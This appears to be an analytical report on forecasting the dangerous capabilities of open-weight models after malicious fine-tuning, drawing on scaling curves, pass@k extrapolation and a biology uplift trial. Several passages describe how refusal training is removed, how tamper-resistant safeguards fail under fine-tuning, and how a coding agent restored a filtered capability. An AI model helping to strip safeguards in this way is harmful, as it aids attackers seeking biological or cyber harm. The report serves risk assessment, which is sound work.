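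Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, it completes the task with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

If a larger model gets each step right with probability 0.99, the figure is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent.

On a test of single steps, the larger model's lead is only 9 points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

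H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps before the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

The model in the first row would complete almost no 20-step tasks, so an assessor who tested only those would have little warning of what the model in the last row could do. Testing only single steps would show steady progress, but the assessor could miss how much that progress mattered.

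The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't stay constant. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent within 15 steps. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps. Models also made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, and increasing model size didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

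Checking has the opposite effect. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, and someone can recognise every failure and allow one independent retry, the chance of passing each step rises to

1 − 0.1² = 0.99.

Allowing one retry per step therefore raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 12 to 82 percent, with no change to the model. Retrying is more realistic in hacking than in a laboratory, where mistakes take longer to discover.

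*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a dispute over whether large models gain abilities suddenly. Some studies report tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, after which scores rise sharply. Critics reply that the jump often comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and that it disappears when researchers measure the probability the model gives to the right answer. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found tipping points on two multiple-choice tests using smoother measures.

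The critics' explanation is only partly reassuring for risk assessment. An exploit either works or fails, so all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. It is also unsafe to assume that a flat score will stay flat in larger models. According to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), a multiple-choice score can stay flat because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, and then rise sharply.

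### Other families, later generations and other fields

Applying the Llama and Qwen results to another model family assumes that its developer trained the different sizes in a similar way. Even trends that look smooth on a chart can be less dependable than they appear. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict large models' task scores from the pretraining results of small ones. The scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Biology knowledge may be one of the more predictable cases, since it rose with size in both the Llama and Qwen families, but the evidence comes from only those two families.

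For later generations of models, the trend may keep its shape while the whole curve shifts up or down. Newer models tend to score higher at the same size, as the densing law describes, so a curve drawn from 2024 models probably underestimates a 2026 model. Better safeguards could lower the curve. The models in the Safety Gap study had ordinary refusal training, and Dombrowski and colleagues don't know how models built to resist tampering would compare. So far the difference might be small, since Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these safeguards fail after several hundred steps of malicious fine-tuning, and filtering the training data would have a larger effect.

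Results don't transfer easily between fields. Wallace and colleagues improved gpt-oss-120b more in biology than in cyberattack, mainly because removing refusals and adding a web browser helped only in biology. Applying either gain to a new field, such as chemistry, would therefore be a guess. A better estimate would consider how often the released model refuses in that field, whether a search tool would supply what it lacks, and how much its developer has already trained it on such work.

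Even within cybersecurity, a result for one kind of work may not hold for another. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more hacking challenges when they could spend more on each one, but on a test of defensive work, neither extra spending nor more tool use meaningfully improved their results.

### Larger training budgets

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on roughly one scale of effort, so its study can't show what ten times the money would have bought. Research on reinforcement learning gives some idea of the likely shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing increases, slow at first, then fast, then flat. The curve is

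R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the score after using an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the score at which the curve flattens. C_mid is the amount of compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Early on, this curve is hard to distinguish from a simpler one that adds the same number of points with every doubling. In a hypothetical example, a model starts at 30 percent, levels off at 60, and reaches half of that gain after 100 units of compute (with B = 1). A forecaster measures the model at 50 and 100 units and extends the simpler curve from those two points.

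| Computing | Simple forecast | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units (measured) | 40% | 40% |
| 100 units (measured) | 45% | 45% |
| 200 units | 50% | 50% |
| 400 units | 55% | 54% |
| 1,600 units | 65% | 58% |

The forecast is exactly right at twice the largest measured budget and 7 points too high at sixteen times. Forecasts from real experiments hold over a similar range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both kinds of curve fitted the measured scores closely, and forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the measured computing. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more, so forecasts for cyber attack, which depends on both, may also be less reliable.

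Another method or better data could raise A, the level at which the curve flattens, so a flat curve doesn't show a fixed limit on the checkpoint. The fitted curves describe performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they may not hold for unfamiliar tasks.

Model size also seems to matter in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model needed one sixth as much computing for reinforcement learning as an 8B model to match and then pass its performance. If that held in dangerous fields, an attacker with a fixed budget would often do better to start from the larger model. But the comparison covered only one pair of models, which differed in design as well as size, and it did not test any dangerous field.

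Attackers can also use part of their computing budget to run the model instead of training it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing between the two and found that even a small budget could substantially improve hacking performance. It recommends that testers keep raising the budget until scores stop rising.

A test with a low spending limit can make it look as if a model wouldn't do better with more money. *Beyond Success Rate* replayed completed hacking attempts and counted as failures any that had not succeeded within 80 cents of spending. This made almost no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, but only because the original run already had a low limit. The paper warns against concluding that the model can't benefit from more money.

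### Would 367 tries be enough?

Wallace and colleagues extended a curve to estimate that solving 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges would take 367 tries. Measuring this directly would have taken hundreds of attempts at every challenge, because the standard method for calculating pass@k needs at least k attempts at each problem. They call the estimate naive and give no margin of error. The target is also a little unclear, since a caption in the same study says it would take hundreds of attempts to reach a professional level of 50 percent.

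Their formula gives every challenge the same success rate and assumes that extra attempts lose value because a model's attempts resemble each other. But progress would slow in much the same way if the attempts were independent and some challenges were far harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks very quickly with more attempts, but the average over a set of problems shrinks slowly because the hardest ones remain unsolved long after the others are solved.

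In each of three hypothetical sets of 100 challenges, a model succeeds about 10 percent of the time on the first try. In the first set, every challenge is equally hard. In the second, the model has a 20 percent chance per try on half the challenges and a 0.2 percent chance on the rest. The third is the same as the second, except that the model can never solve the harder half.

| Tries per challenge | All equally hard | Half easy, half very hard | Half easy, half impossible |
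|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 59% | 50% |
| 367 | Almost 100% | 76% | 50% |

If all the challenges were equally hard, the model would solve 75 percent of them in 14 tries. With the very hard ones included, it takes about 350 tries, and with the impossible ones, it never reaches 75 percent. After 12 tries, the last two columns differ by one point, so a tester who stopped there could not tell them apart. The formula that Wallace and colleagues used assumes that the model eventually solves everything, which rules out the last column.

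Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose a better way to forecast pass@k in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They estimate how difficulty varies across the problems and make more attempts at the hard ones, which largely determine the success rate after many attempts. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They also point out that pass@k values calculated from the same attempts are not independent, which ordinary curve fitting ignores. OpenAI's study doesn't explain how it fitted its curve, so it may have the same weakness.

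Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. An attacker whose agent reads the error messages and changes its approach may need fewer tries than forecasts based on that assumption suggest.

An attacker working privately on a copy of open-source code may be able to make 367 tries at modest cost. The total would be about $440 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $31,000 with Claude Opus if each try cost what AISI paid for a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack, which was a different task.

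On a live system, the main obstacle is detection. If each failed attempt had a 2 percent chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making 367 without being noticed would be

0.98³⁶⁷ ≈ 0.06 percent.

Some attempts also change the system they target, so the next attempt can't start from the same point. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* therefore recommends assessing such cases separately.

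The average success rate over a set of challenges may be the wrong measure. An attacker who will accept any victim can try many targets and exploit the weakest, so a low average might be enough. But if the attacker needs to breach a particular well-defended target, the task may be more like the hardest challenge in the set, where even thousands of tries might fail.

### Attackers with less expertise

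OpenAI's study assumed an attacker who already had strong technical skills. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps, could make that assumption less important. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a small experiment with an open-weight biological AI model. The model's developers had left certain data out of its training for safety reasons, and an expert had earlier spent several weeks partly restoring the ability it lacked as a result. One of the three, who had no background in biology, repeated the work in a weekend for about $760, using a coding agent that never refused.

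The experiment shows less than that comparison suggests. The person was an AI engineer, so the result doesn't show what someone without either kind of expertise could do. The agent could also use published code that the expert hadn't had. There was no control group, and the improvement on data the model hadn't seen in training was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk, because better models are already public. The altered model was also a specialised biological model, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

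A coding agent that handles much of the engineering could help more people reach a model's capability ceiling without raising that ceiling. This could matter particularly for large models. FAR.AI needed a separate set-up to alter the 405B Llama model, and a good coding agent might do that kind of work for an attacker, though the attacker would still need expensive hardware.

It also wouldn't supply data that isn't available. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The scientific data behind it cost around $12 billion to produce. They think data may be a strong barrier to harmful biological models too, but are unsure how far this holds across tasks. As training becomes easier, forecasts based on attackers' lack of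 engineering skill will go out of date faster than those based on their lack of data.

### From test scores to harm

A high biology score is worrying mainly if it means the model would help someone do things they couldn't otherwise do. The most direct public test of this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelling the main steps in producing a virus. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

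Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a larger effect on an easier task, with expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, though it counts against a very large effect.

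The partial results look slightly better for AI. People who had AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it. They also got further through most tasks. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

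It is tempting to compound this estimate over several tasks, as with the 20-step example. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give

1.42³ ≈ 2.9,

or almost three times the chance of finishing. The researchers' own estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task figure assumes that AI helps equally with every task and that success on one is unrelated to success on the next. Neither is likely, since the same capable people tend to do well throughout.

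Applied to the 6.6 percent success rate without AI, that interval implies a success rate of about 5 to 16 percent with AI. Most novices would fail even at the upper end, but the increase would still be serious if many people were trying.

How the participants used the models helps explain the gap between benchmarks and practice. Experts, who know what to ask, write most benchmark questions in technical language. The novices often didn't know what to ask and couldn't always spot a wrong answer. The models gave them useful instructions for growing cells but frequently made errors in the more technical design work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text can't.

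The trial can also be roughly compared with the gpt-oss results, because participants could use o3, the closed model that beat the tuned gpt-oss-120b on most of OpenAI's tests. They had other leading models from June to August 2025 as well, all with their safety filters off. Models around that level apparently gave novices modest help at most. But participants chose freely among the models, so the trial doesn't show what o3 contributed by itself, and nobody has run the same trial with an altered open-weight model.

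The age of those models is a bigger problem. By 2026, open-weight models had probably overtaken o3 in general capability, and people had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because later tools make fewer of the errors that held the participants back. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials provided and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might also have more skill or more time.

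Harm also depends on defences that no model test includes. Steph Guerra of RAND recommends making each step towards an attack harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early. A country could reduce the harm a model is likely to cause by improving its screening, or increase it by letting screening lapse, without changing the model's score. The trial can't settle the question for cyber attacks, where the work is entirely digital and an agent may be able to do much of it without a person.

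### The study that would answer the size question

Sinha and colleagues declined to state a general law because they had no more than four model sizes from any family. A useful experiment would use at least five models from one family, trained by the same developer on the same data. Researchers could fit a curve to all but the largest model, publish a forecast for that one, and then test the forecast.

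Researchers should fine-tune every model at the same set of spending levels. A second comparison, with the same training examples for every model, would show whether larger models learn more from each example or just start ahead. The highest spending level should be high enough for scores to level off, since a score that is still rising is below the capability ceiling.

The researchers would also need several training methods, because a method that suits a large model may suit a small one badly. Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard way to do such tests, and that results can change with the training settings, the examples and the type of attack. Repeating each run would show how much is chance. The work adds up quickly:

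5 sizes × 3 budgets × 3 methods × 3 repeats = 135 training runs

for each field. Trying every method on the small models and only the winner on the large ones would be cheaper, but it would assume that the same method is best at every size, which is one of the things the study should find out.

The test tasks must be new and private, so that no model could have trained on them. They should include long tasks with credit for each stage completed. There also need to be many of them to detect small differences between models. If two models each answer n questions and score around 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.5 / n), assuming their errors are independent. For a 3-point difference to be twice the standard error, n has to be about 2,200. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number needed, but OpenAI's two troubleshooting tests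 had only 108 and 52 questions.

The closed model for comparison should be a helpful-only version with the same tools and, ideally, the same domain training.

The experiment would produce the very models whose danger it is meant to assess, so a developer or government laboratory would have to run it on isolated machines, limit who could reach the altered weights, and delete them afterwards. It could publish scores by model size and budget but withhold the training data and methods. That would conflict with the openness about methods that Casper and colleagues want, and outsiders would have to take more on trust. They would have to take less on trust if independent reviewers could see the results as well as the plans. METR did not have that access when it advised OpenAI. Researchers could also repeat the design in a harmless field and publish everything. Others could then check the method,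 but not whether the same curve holds in biology or cyber attack.
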